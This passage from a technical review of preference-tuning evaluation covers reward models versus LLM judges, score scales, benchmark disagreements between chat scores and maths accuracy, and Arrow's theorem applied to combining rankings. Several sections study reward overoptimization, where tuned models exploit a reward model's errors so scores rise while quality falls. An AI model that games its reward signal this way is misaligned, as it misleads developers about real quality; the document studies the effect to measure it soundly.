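Replacing the LLM judge with a reward model removes two sources of disagreement, because a reward model needs no judging instructions and gives practically the same scores each time it scores the same answers. But the researcher must then decide how to turn the scores into a ranking, and must check whether any of the methods used the same reward model, or a closely related one, in training.

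### From scores to a ranking

Suppose two methods answer the same three prompts and a reward model scores the answers:

| | Method A | Method B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Prompt 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | A |
| Prompt 3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | B |
| Mean | 1.17 | 1.83 | B |

A wins on two of the three prompts, but B has the higher mean because of a single answer. If a second reward model puts all six answers in the same order but passes its output through $\sigma$, so that every score lies between 0 and 1, the means become 0.76 for A and 0.71 for B, and A leads on both wins and mean score. Two reward models can order every pair of answers the same way and still rank the methods differently by mean score. Counting wins avoids this problem, but it gives a lead of 0.01 the same weight as a lead of 4.

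The Bradley-Terry model offers a compromise, because it converts each gap into a probability. Gaps of 1, 1 and −4 give A a 73%, 73% and 2% chance of being preferred, or 49% on average, so the two methods are about level. This works only if the reward model's gaps correspond to such probabilities, and many reward models use other scales. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) used eight reward models to score answers from 63 chat systems to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard v0.1. Some of the reward models gave scores in a narrow range, such as −0.1 to 0.4, and others in a range such as −3,000 to 5,000.

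*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that even the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, because Bradley-Terry training allows a different constant to be added to the scores for each prompt. The constant cancels when two methods answer the same prompts, but not when they answer different prompts or when a researcher takes the median or minimum score of several reward models. To make such combinations of scores meaningful, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

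Reward models' lack of a common scale also complicates corrections for length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) tests a widely used correction that subtracts a fixed amount per character, set at 0.001 points. In the Mistral-Instruct setup of the SimPO table, CPO's answers average 1,437 characters more than DPO's, so CPO would lose 1.4 points relative to DPO. That loss would decide the comparison on a scale from −0.1 to 0.4 but would be negligible on one from −3,000 to 5,000. The method proposed in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* instead estimates the effect of length from the reward model's own scores. To rank models, it uses the scores of about 150,000 answers from the AlpacaEval leaderboard.

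The choice between means and wins mattered little for the reward models in *JuStRank*. It mattered most for ArmoRM, whose mean scores put 10% of system pairs in the opposite order to human voters, compared with 12% for its win counts. It can matter much more for other scorers. When Gera and colleagues asked the LLM Mistral Large whether each answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score, the order was reversed for 14% of pairs with means and 29% with wins. Such scores cluster near 0 and 1, so tiny differences decide many of the wins.

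### Agreement on finished chat systems

Gera and colleagues compared the eight reward models with ten LLMs that each judged the answers in four ways, for a total of 48 setups. They checked each setup's ranking against human votes on hard English prompts from Chatbot Arena. The best reward model, URM, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.82 with the human ranking. The best LLM judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 0.83 with nine times as many parameters. With mean scores, the eight reward models averaged a tau of 0.75, while the LLM judges averaged 0.71 when they compared each answer with a baseline's, as Arena-Hard does.

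Two judges can agree with people equally often and still rank the models differently. URM and Qwen each order about 9% of the pairs differently from people, so they could disagree with each other on anything from almost none of the pairs to 17.5%. Most of the 48 setups rated a system called Athene-70B too highly, and many ranked it first. They also tended to underrate an older GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 across the setups.

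Reward models also exaggerate the gaps between systems. Gera and colleagues measured this with a curve whose parameter $\alpha$ is 1 when a scorer's win rates match those of human voters and rises as they become more extreme. For the eight reward models, $\alpha$ was between 1.4 and 2.5. At $\alpha = 2$, a human win rate of 80% becomes 90% under the scorer, and 60% becomes 65%. The order of the systems stays the same, but a five-point lead on a reward model may be smaller in human votes.

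Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran a similar comparison with 20 chat systems and about 16,000 human votes. They measured how often each scorer chose the same answer as the voter and how well its overall ranking matched the human one. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, so their values of Kendall's tau convert into numbers of reversed pairs:

| Scorer | Type | Agreement with single votes (%) | Reversed pairs of systems |
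|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (002), Arena-Hard instructions | LLM judge | 65.7 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard instructions | LLM judge | 67.3 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (001), Arena-Hard instructions | LLM judge | 62.6 | 14 |
| Athene-RM-70B | Reward model | 66.6 | 17 |
| Athene-RM-8B | Reward model | 64.6 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, AlpacaEval instructions | LLM judge | 65.3 | 26 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Reward model | 62.9 | 31 |

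The older Gemini judge and Starling agree with individual votes about equally often, but Starling ranks more than twice as many pairs of systems in the wrong order, probably because its mistakes favour particular systems more consistently. A scorer's accuracy on single answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it ranks systems.

These results are encouraging for reward models, but the systems differed more in ability than models trained with different preference-tuning methods mostly do. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) make this objection to tests of LLM judges in general. They argue that such tests differ substantially from model development, where people compare systems of similar ability.

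Correlations over a whole data set can hide the same weakness. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored several answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. About three quarters of the variation in its scores was between prompts, so the overall figure mostly reflected agreement about which prompts got good answers. Landesberg grants that overall measures can still work for benchmarking models, but when two methods answer the same prompts, only differences within prompts can distinguish them.

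Reward models have the advantage here of giving continuous scores, which almost never tie. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and tied two thirds of the pairs.

### Agreement on tuned checkpoints

There is less evidence on tuned checkpoints. In a large sweep of training algorithms, Spangher and colleagues scored 18 methods with two reward models from Google's Gemma family, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, the two reward models ranked 4 of 146 untied pairs of methods in opposite orders, a swap rate of 3%. On conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, they ranked all 147 untied pairs in the same order. By comparison, the swap rate between benchmarks in the SimPO table was 27%.

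The top-scoring method for summaries depends on which reward model is used. IPO and REINFORCE with a baseline tie for first at 66% with the smaller one, one point ahead of GRPO, but GRPO leads them both by six points with the larger one.

The low swap rate does not show that reward models in general agree about methods. The two scorers are from the same model family, and the smaller one also supplied the reward during training. If both scored the same 200 answers from each method, chance variation in those prompts and answers also affected both sets of scores. Two reward models from different developers, trained on different preference data, could easily disagree more.

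How often reward models and LLM judges disagree about preference-tuning methods remains an open question. To answer it, a reward model and an LLM judge would need to score the same tuned checkpoints for many methods. *JuStRank* and the comparison by Frick and colleagues used finished chat models, and Spangher and colleagues compared two reward models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) used three reward models and three GPT-5 judges, but to study ways of choosing training data for one method, online DPO.

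### How a score can rise while quality falls

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data, and tuning moves a model's answers away from that data. This leads to overoptimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising after the quality of the answers has begun to fall.

Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length $L$, in hundreds of words, and equals $-(L-3)^2$, so that 300 words is ideal. The reward model measures this quality correctly but adds a point for every hundred words, so its score is $-(L-3)^2 + L$. As answers grow from 200 to 300 words, quality rises from −1 to 0 and the score rises from 1 to 3. From 300 to 350 words, the score rises to its maximum of 3.25, but quality falls to −0.25. A method that optimizes more strongly gets closer to 350 words, so the reward model ranks it above a method that stopped at 300.

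Spangher and colleagues report that models that had collapsed into repeating one output sometimes got artificially high rewards, so a reward model's error need not be a simple bonus for length.

Eisenstein and colleagues examined how far such errors are specific to one reward model. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then trained each one as a reward model five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. Their accuracies on ordinary test data were nearly the same. For example, the largest models averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

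The reward models' scores differed much more on answers that one of them had selected. When a reward model picked the best of several sampled answers, reward models from the same pretraining run scored its picks somewhat lower than it did, and those from other pretraining runs scored them much lower. Given the same 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half of the time. Reinforcement learning widened the differences in scores, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak.

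Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five reward models into an ensemble. This made the score more robust, particularly when the five came from different pretraining runs, but all five shared some errors. Models tuned for summary quality still became too wordy, those tuned for factual consistency wrote too little, and assistants tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answers.

Those were small T5 models from 2023, but later reward models have conflicting biases too, as the test with wordy and concise maths answers showed. Frick and colleagues also found large differences on programming problems, where they paired a correct program with a faulty one. The reward model OffsetBias scored the correct program higher 74% of the time, and InternLM2-7B did so 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. A baseline that, judging by its name, rewards only length managed 31%, so the correct program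 was probably the shorter one in most pairs. On prompts like these, two reward models could disagree about whether a method that produces terse answers is better than one that produces wordy answers.

### When the yardstick helped with the training

An evaluation is circular when it scores a model with the same reward model that was used to train it, or to label or select its training data. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* gives an example from search engines. If the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method, define which documents are relevant, BM25 gets a perfect score however bad its results are.

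Circularity can reverse the order of two methods. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's quality plus an error, and that among the answers to a prompt the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. Method A trains a model to write the answer that this reward model would score highest among 16 samples. The best of 16 draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so A's average score rises by 2.5, but only half of that rise, 1.25, is quality. Method B uses human labels and improves quality by 1.5 without exploiting the reward model's errors, so its score also rises by 1.5. The reward model therefore ranks A above B, although B improves quality more.

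| Measure | Gain of A | Gain of B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model used to train A | 2.50 | 1.50 | A |
| A relative with half of its error variance in common | 1.87 | 1.50 | A |
| A reward model with unrelated errors | 1.25 | 1.50 | B |
| True quality | 1.25 | 1.50 | B |

Scoring more prompts would not correct the first two rows. Using a different reward model is not enough if it shares a pretrained model or preference data with the one used in training. For this reason, Eisenstein and colleagues supplemented their main evaluator, a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences, with an LLM judge, PaLM 2, that had not seen those preferences.

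If all the methods learned from the reward model that scores them, every score is inflated, most of all for the method that learned the reward model's preferences best. Researchers can reasonably use these scores to compare how well algorithms optimize a given reward, but the scores are much weaker evidence of which method produces better answers. The comparison becomes more misleading when the methods' labels come from different sources. For example, some of the later Llama-3-Instruct checkpoints released with SimPO learned from pairs that a strong reward model had selected, so that reward model would be a poor choice for comparing them with checkpoints trained on GPT-4's labels.

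*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning explores new answers, so it can find ones that the reward model overrates. Ordinary DPO's typical problem is instead overfitting to its fixed set of preference pairs. Scoring both methods with the reward model used for reinforcement learning should therefore put DPO at a disadvantage.

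Spangher and colleagues' results do not show this effect. No method's win rate fell on either task when the 7B reward model replaced the 2B one as scorer, although win rates should have fallen if training had mainly exploited errors specific to the 2B model. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, gained ten points on summaries, more than any other method. This is only weak evidence against circularity, because the 7B model may have many of the same errors and may be biased toward tuned models over the SFT baseline.

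*Random Is Hard to Beat* lists the same reward models and GPT-5 judges both for labelling preferences and for measuring win rates. Researchers could use a set-up like this to run the direct test for preference leakage described earlier.

### Does a good test score make a good yardstick?

Researchers often choose a reward model for its accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench. Two studies from 2024 tested whether that accuracy predicts the quality of the language models trained with the reward model.

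In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by reversing different shares of the labels in their training data. They treated each in turn as the "golden" model that defines true quality and the other nine as imperfect copies. They optimized a language model against each copy and measured how much of the possible gain in golden score the language model achieved.

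Accuracy predicted that result only loosely. Kendall's tau was 0.66 when the reward model selected the best of several answers and 0.47 when PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained the language model, which means the less accurate reward model gave the better result in about 17% and 27% of comparisons, respectively. Wen and colleagues also derived how much overoptimization to expect at each level of accuracy, assuming normally distributed scores and errors, but reward models with similar accuracy departed from these predictions in quite different ways. They used PPO without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so ordinary training, which includes one, might show a closer link between accuracy and results. Their golden models were also reward models, not people.

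Frick and colleagues used human votes instead. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO nine times, changing only the reward model used to choose the preference pairs. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 answers from the starting model. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a randomly drawn rank that was the same for all nine reward models. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained models and three unaltered Llama models without knowing which was which.

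The model tuned with the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, had an Arena score of 1216, and the one tuned with the worst, Nemotron-4-340B, had a score of 1172. On the usual Arena scale, that gap means the first model would beat the second about 56% of the time. The starting model scored 1178, and four of the nine tuned models scored slightly lower, although within the margin of error.

A reward model's agreement with single human votes predicted these scores best, with a correlation of up to about 0.8. Accuracy in its weakest categories was a better predictor than average accuracy, perhaps because tuning exploits any weak spot. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results, and a reward model's ability to rank the 20 chat systems had almost no correlation with them.

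With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues tried many measures before identifying the best. They also chose the nine partly for their high scores on RewardBench, so those scores vary little, and that alone could weaken or even reverse a correlation.

*JuStRank* provides a partial check, because five of the nine reward models appear in both studies (Skywork in a newer version):

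| Reward model | Tau with the human ranking of systems, *JuStRank* | Arena score of the model trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 0.80 | 1189 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 1176 |
| OffsetBias | 0.76 | 1200 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.73 | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.73 | 1173 |

Five of the ten pairs of reward models have opposite orders in the two columns, as many as we would expect by chance. The two InternLM2 reward models rank chat systems about equally well, but the smaller one produced a clearly better model. Five reward models are too few to show that ranking chat systems well is unrelated to producing good models, but the result matches the near-zero correlation that Frick and colleagues found.

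A reward model that works well for training may therefore be mediocre for evaluation, and vice versa. For comparing methods, how well it ranks systems matters more than its accuracy on single pairs, and RewardBench is a weak substitute for either measure. *JuStRank* also found that scorers that did better on RewardBench were not always better at ranking systems. The most relevant test would use checkpoints tuned from one SFT model, with labels produced independently of the reward model being tested.

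## Human votes and tasks with right answers: evidence of real differences

If Arena-Hard ranks one method above another because the method makes a model better at technical problems, the ranking should hold after retraining with new seeds, changing the judge and using new prompts of the same kind. The method should also win on a technical test that needs no judge, such as maths problems with numerical answers. This test is needed because judges share biases, such as a preference for long answers, which could produce the same ranking across seeds, judges and prompts but don't affect whether a numerical answer is correct.

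Nobody seems to have published a comparison of preference-tuning methods that meets all four conditions. But the last condition is easy to check for the SimPO table, because Meng and colleagues also tested the same models on six tasks with right answers.

### Better chat scores, worse mathematics

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by at most about three points, and accuracy on TruthfulQA usually rose. The large changes were on GSM8K, a grade-school maths test. SimPO had the highest length-controlled win rate in all four setups, yet it lowered GSM8K accuracy in all four, by between 5 and 18 points. R-DPO had the largest fall, from 68.7% to 43.9% in Llama-3-Instruct.

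The chat benchmarks disagree with GSM8K about the nine methods far more often than they disagree with each other:

| Setup | Swaps, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard | Swaps, AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K | Swaps, Arena-Hard and GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 5 / 36 | 28 / 36 | 29 / 36 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 4 / 36 | 30 / 36 | 26 / 36 |
| Mistral-Base | 9 / 36 | 20 / 36 | 23 / 36 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 20 / 35 | 24 / 35 | 23 / 36 |
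| All four | 38 / 143 (27%) | 102 / 143 (71%) | 101 / 144 (70%) |

Prompt noise is an unlikely explanation, because it alone cannot push the expected swap rate above 50%. Some gaps are also very large. In Llama-3-Base, SimPO leads ORPO by 9.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 but trails it by 18.5 on GSM8K, and both gaps exceed six standard errors.

In the two Llama setups, the methods divide neatly into four whose loss includes an SFT term on the chosen answer (RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO) and five whose loss doesn't.

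| Setup | Methods | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | Starting model | 6.2 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | Four with an SFT term | 10.8 to 12.3 | 44.3 to 50.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | Five without | 14.2 to 22.0 | 22.7 to 39.3 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | Starting model | 26.0 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | Four with an SFT term | 26.9 to 31.3 | 64.6 to 67.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | Five without | 33.1 to 44.7 | 43.9 to 58.2 |

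The ranges don't overlap, so all 20 pairs with one method from each group swap order in both setups. There are 126 ways to pick four methods out of nine, so if the SFT term made no difference, the four methods that have one would take the top four places on GSM8K with a probability of 1/126.

A correct and an incorrect solution may differ in a single token, as in 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5. Meng and colleagues suggest that a loss that depends only on the gap between the two can make both less likely, and that an SFT term makes the correct one more likely again. The Mistral results fit this explanation less well. In Mistral-Base, RRHF fell from 28.1% to 4.8% despite its SFT term, and KTO scored second best without one. In Mistral-Instruct, all nine methods scored within about five points of each other.

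Meng and colleagues also ran a direct experiment. When they repeated the Llama-3-Instruct training with better-labelled pairs, they tried SimPO with and without an added SFT term. The term raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% and lowered the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. One run of each version is not conclusive, but both changes are several times the prompt noise.

### How much depends on the learning rate

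Users of the released Llama SimPO checkpoint complained that it had become worse at maths and knowledge questions. Meng and colleagues responded by training the same starting model at lower learning rates, and tested the results with ZeroEval, a different version of the two tasks:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | GSM8K, ZeroEval (%) | MMLU, ZeroEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
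| SimPO, learning rate 4e-7 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, learning rate 5e-7 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 1e-6 (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

At a learning rate of 5e-7, SimPO keeps two thirds of its gain on AlpacaEval 2 and loses only 1.5 points on maths. Doubling the rate adds 9 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lowers the GSM8K score by almost 20. The lower rate looks like a better trade-off than the SFT term, which reduced the win rate by 12 points and still left GSM8K nearly 5 points below the starting model.

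Much of what looked like an effect of SimPO's loss may therefore come from the learning rate. Researchers who choose a learning rate by chat scores alone will tend to choose one that hurts maths. The starting model also matters, since SimPO kept Gemma-2-9B's original GSM8K and MMLU performance and the learning rate made little difference there. The reversals between chat and maths are real differences between the Llama checkpoints, but they are not enough to conclude that SimPO as a method trades maths for chat.

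### Do technical prompts explain the original swaps?

The two chat benchmarks use quite different prompts. AlpacaEval 2 includes questions such as what language people speak in Argentina and how to tell whether somebody is interested in a conversation or just being polite. Arena-Hard v0.1 leans towards programming, data and mathematics. For example, one user asks how to build a chatbot that answers questions from spreadsheets and PDF files.

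If differences in technical skill explained the 38 swaps between the two benchmarks, GSM8K should usually agree with Arena-Hard. It agrees with Arena-Hard in 20 of them and with AlpacaEval 2 in the other 18, about what chance would produce. GSM8K contains only simple word problems and could miss a difference in programming skill, so a coding test would be a useful second check.

CPO's lead over DPO in Mistral-Instruct was one of the best candidates for a real reversal, but the results on tasks with right answers don't support it. CPO scores 38.7% on GSM8K and DPO 40.3%, a gap of less than one standard error. Liu and colleagues, whose survey followed the same training recipe, report 10.1% for CPO and 11.0% for DPO on the harder MATH problems. On IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, CPO scores 38.8% and DPO 49.0%, a gap of about three standard errors. These results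 fit the explanation based on length better than the idea that CPO teaches technical skill.

There is another reason to doubt that subject matter explains much. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) replaced the Arena-Hard questions with ones from popular non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, and the order of the models hardly changed. Changing the baseline model had a larger effect. The judge in this test was GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge might notice more technical mistakes.

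### Style, substance and the two stages of training

*Style Outweighs Substance* mainly tests whether a judge's preferences track safety, knowledge and instruction following. Feuer and colleagues first asked judges to score answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Across models, the average style score correlated almost perfectly with the overall score for all four judges. The average correlation with the overall score was 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

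They then altered one tuned model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again on Arena-Hard. Changing one important fact in each answer cut the model's score by 13%, making the answers terse cut it by 63%, and making them sarcastic cut it by 96%. This suggests that the judge was lenient about errors, but the comparison is uneven because the sarcastic version changed the tone of the whole answer while the false version changed a single statement. The instructions for the terse version also called for removing tips and code comments that some readers would want.

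For a measure without such preferences, Feuer and colleagues combined existing tests into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 questions with known answers. They used it to compare SFT with the preference stage on Llama-3-8B. In SFT, more data and more varied prompts were the best predictors of higher scores. Adding DPO afterwards mostly moved the judged score:

| SFT data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
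|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Knowledge scores, which in SOS-Bench cover maths, coding and reasoning, fell each time. The choice of SFT data affected instruction following and safety more than DPO did. Before DPO, the Magpie model scored far higher than the Tulu model on Arena-Hard but worse on all three other measures.

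Five preference-tuning methods applied to the UltraChat model show a similar conflict:

| Method | Arena-Hard | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 15.7 | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 |
| R-DPO | 13.6 | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 |

Arena-Hard and knowledge rank nine of the ten pairs differently, but Arena-Hard and safety do so for only three of nine untied pairs. ORPO's lead in knowledge and its deficit in safety are both well outside the margin of error. The paper is not fully consistent, since the previous table gives DPO a different safety score, 48.5, and the UltraChat model's Arena-Hard score before tuning is 9.2 in one place and 4.4 in another. These models appear to include checkpoints released with SimPO, so the results retest the same training runs and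 can't rule out chance differences between random seeds.

The abstract's claim that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures is too strong. Across eight leading chat systems, Arena-Hard correlated at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests that mostly have right answers. With eight systems, an observed correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9.

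Later work suggests another way to read the finding about style. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found that judges' scores on most of the five criteria correlated with each other at more than 0.93. If a judge forms one general impression and repeats it under several criteria, its style and overall scores will correlate almost perfectly, whatever the impression depends on. For individual Arena-Hard verdicts, the five scores left 26% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdict unexplained, and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The unexplained variance may not be random, because a judge may have good reasons that the criteria omit.

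Feuer and colleagues also argue that Arena-Hard's conversion of verdicts into a ranking hides this uncertainty, because the criteria then explain 99.8% of the variance. But averaging hundreds of verdicts would remove random deviations anyway, so the smooth ranking is a problem only if the deviations favour particular models. The 2026 audit by Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias, so the 2024 findings on length may not hold for newer judges and other instructions.

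### What a right answer measures

Tests with an answer key also have distortions. The released SimPO checkpoint scored 0.6 points below its starting model on MMLU when the prompt included five worked examples, but 6.8 points below it on ZeroEval's version of the test. Both versions cover the same subject matter, so part of the larger drop may reflect how the model responds to the format.

Results on GSM8K and MATH differ in a similar way. DPO lowered Llama-3-Instruct's score on GSM8K by 18.9 points, while Liu and colleagues report a loss of only 1.1 points on MATH. A general loss of mathematical ability should have shown up on both, although MATH is much harder and separates these models poorly, as it did in Li's experiments.

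Chat templates can have even larger effects. Feuer and colleagues gave a Mistral-7B model trained on UltraChat three different templates, and it scored 38.7, 35.4 and 8.2 for instruction following. That makes ORPO's lead among the survey's Mistral-Base models suspicious. The Mistral-Base SFT model, also trained on UltraChat, scores 3.4% on IFEval. Eight of the nine tuned versions score 8% to 13%, and the ninth, ORPO, scores 28.4%. ORPO leads the runner-up, KTO, by 3.0 points on the six-task average, but by only 0.4 without IFEval. A template that suited ORPO better than the other methods could have produced most of its lead.

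Even so, answer keys are useful for checking claims of general improvement. All nine methods raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's scores on both chat benchmarks, but none raised its average on the survey's six tasks. Only RRHF raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average on those tasks, by 0.1 points.

### What human votes add

Preference tuning is meant to produce answers that people prefer, and maths tests can't show whether it does. Meng and colleagues submitted a Gemma-2-9B model tuned with SimPO to Chatbot Arena. By 16 September 2024 it ranked 25th, while the original model ranked 36th, and it was first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Tuning also raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 51.1% to 72.4%, so in this case the tuned model did better with both human voters and AlpacaEval's automated judge.

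This evidence covers only one model. Meng and colleagues also trained a DPO version of Gemma but give no Arena rank for it, so we can't tell from the votes whether SimPO was the better method. A strong reward model had labelled the training pairs, and the improvement may come more from those labels than from the loss. When Frick and colleagues changed only the labels, a DPO model's Arena score moved by up to 44 points. Han and Kim's human votes don't settle whether SimPO is better either, because they compare finished chat systems.

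Voters may also favour length and style, as the judges do. The tuned Gemma model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 17% longer than the original's. Chen and colleagues found that predictors using only the surface form of two answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench's data. This could happen even if voters didn't care about form, provided the better answers also tended to be longer and better organised. But the result makes agreement between voters and a judge weak evidence that either has identified the more accurate answer.

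A more informative experiment would have people vote blind between SimPO and DPO versions of the same model, trained on the same pairs with several seeds each. Asking for answers of a set length would limit the influence of verbosity, and separate votes on everyday and technical prompts would show whether voters' preferences reverse in the same way as the benchmark results.

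## Social choice theory: combining rankings that conflict

Anyone choosing a method from conflicting rankings must combine them somehow, even if only by trusting one benchmark and ignoring the rest. Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. In this case, the benchmarks are the voters, the methods are the candidates, and each benchmark's ranking is its ballot.

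### A cycle in the SimPO table

An obvious rule is to compare the methods in pairs and call one better if most benchmarks rank it higher. Three methods from the Mistral-Base setup show how this can go wrong. The numbers in brackets are their ranks among the three.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard v0.1 (%) | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 14.7 (1) | 7.0 (3) | 7.3 (2) |
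| IPO | 11.8 (2) | 7.5 (1) | 7.2 (3) |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 (3) | 7.3 (2) | 7.4 (1) |

ORPO beats IPO on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, and IPO beats SLiC-HF on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. But SLiC-HF beats ORPO on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, so the majority rankings form a cycle, and for each method, two of the three benchmarks rank another one higher. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of voting in 1785. The three rankings have the same pattern as the textbook example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). Each benchmark's own ranking is transitive, so this problem differs from that of a single judge whose verdicts are non-transitive.

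The cycle may be entirely due to noise. On Arena-Hard, the three methods lie within half a point, or two and a half wins on 500 prompts, and Meng and colleagues' 95% intervals largely overlap: 6.5 to 8.5 for IPO, 6.2 to 8.5 for SLiC-HF and 5.9 to 7.9 for ORPO. On MT-Bench, adjacent methods differ by a tenth of a grade. Swapping any two adjacent methods on either benchmark would remove the cycle. So does using GPT-4 Turbo as the MT-Bench judge, because SLiC-HF and ORPO then tie at 5.8.

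Cycles are also rare in this table. Nine methods form 84 groups of three, or 336 across the four setups. With these three benchmarks, only this group forms a cycle, whereas random rankings without ties would produce about 19 cycles, or one in every 18 groups. SimPO is a Condorcet winner in all four setups, meaning that a majority of the benchmarks rank it above each other method, although its win over CPO in Mistral-Instruct depends on a 0.1-point difference on MT-Bench.

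The majority ranking for Mistral-Instruct has no cycles, even though AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard order 57% of its pairs differently. When two benchmarks disagree about a pair, the third decides the order. If two rankings are exact opposites, the majority ranking is identical to the third and so cannot contain a cycle. A lack of cycles therefore doesn't show that the benchmarks agree. For Mistral-Instruct, the deciding benchmark is often MT-Bench, which separates the methods least well.

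### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other rule could avoid such trouble. He set out conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Applied to benchmarks, in the form that is now standard, they are:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
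- **Weak Pareto.** If every benchmark ranks A above B, so does the combined ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No benchmark gets its way on every pair that it does not tie, whatever the other rankings are.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The combined order of A and B depends only on how each benchmark orders A and B.

Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule meets all five conditions. Each common way of reading a results table violates at least one condition. Pairwise majority can fail to produce a ranking. Treating AlpacaEval 2 as the headline result and using the other benchmarks only to break ties makes it a dictator in Arrow's sense. Average rank violates independence, as the next example shows.

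The theorem covers rules that use only rankings, so a lead of 0.1 points counts the same as a lead of ten points. Arrow left out the strength of preferences on purpose, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Benchmarks do supply numbers, and a rule that uses them falls outside the theorem. But the economist Amartya Sen, who extended Arrow's framework to numerical utilities, showed that the impossibility remains unless the numbers are comparable between voters. For benchmarks, somebody would have to decide how many points on AlpacaEval 2 make up for a tenth of a grade on MT-Bench.

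### How a third method can reverse two others

Suppose a researcher adds up each method's ranks on the three benchmarks and prefers the lowest total. If the comparison includes only SLiC-HF and ORPO, SLiC-HF comes first on two benchmarks and second on one, for a total of 4, and ORPO's total is 5. SLiC-HF wins. Now IPO and KTO join the comparison:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Rank total |
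|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| SLiC-HF | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| IPO | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
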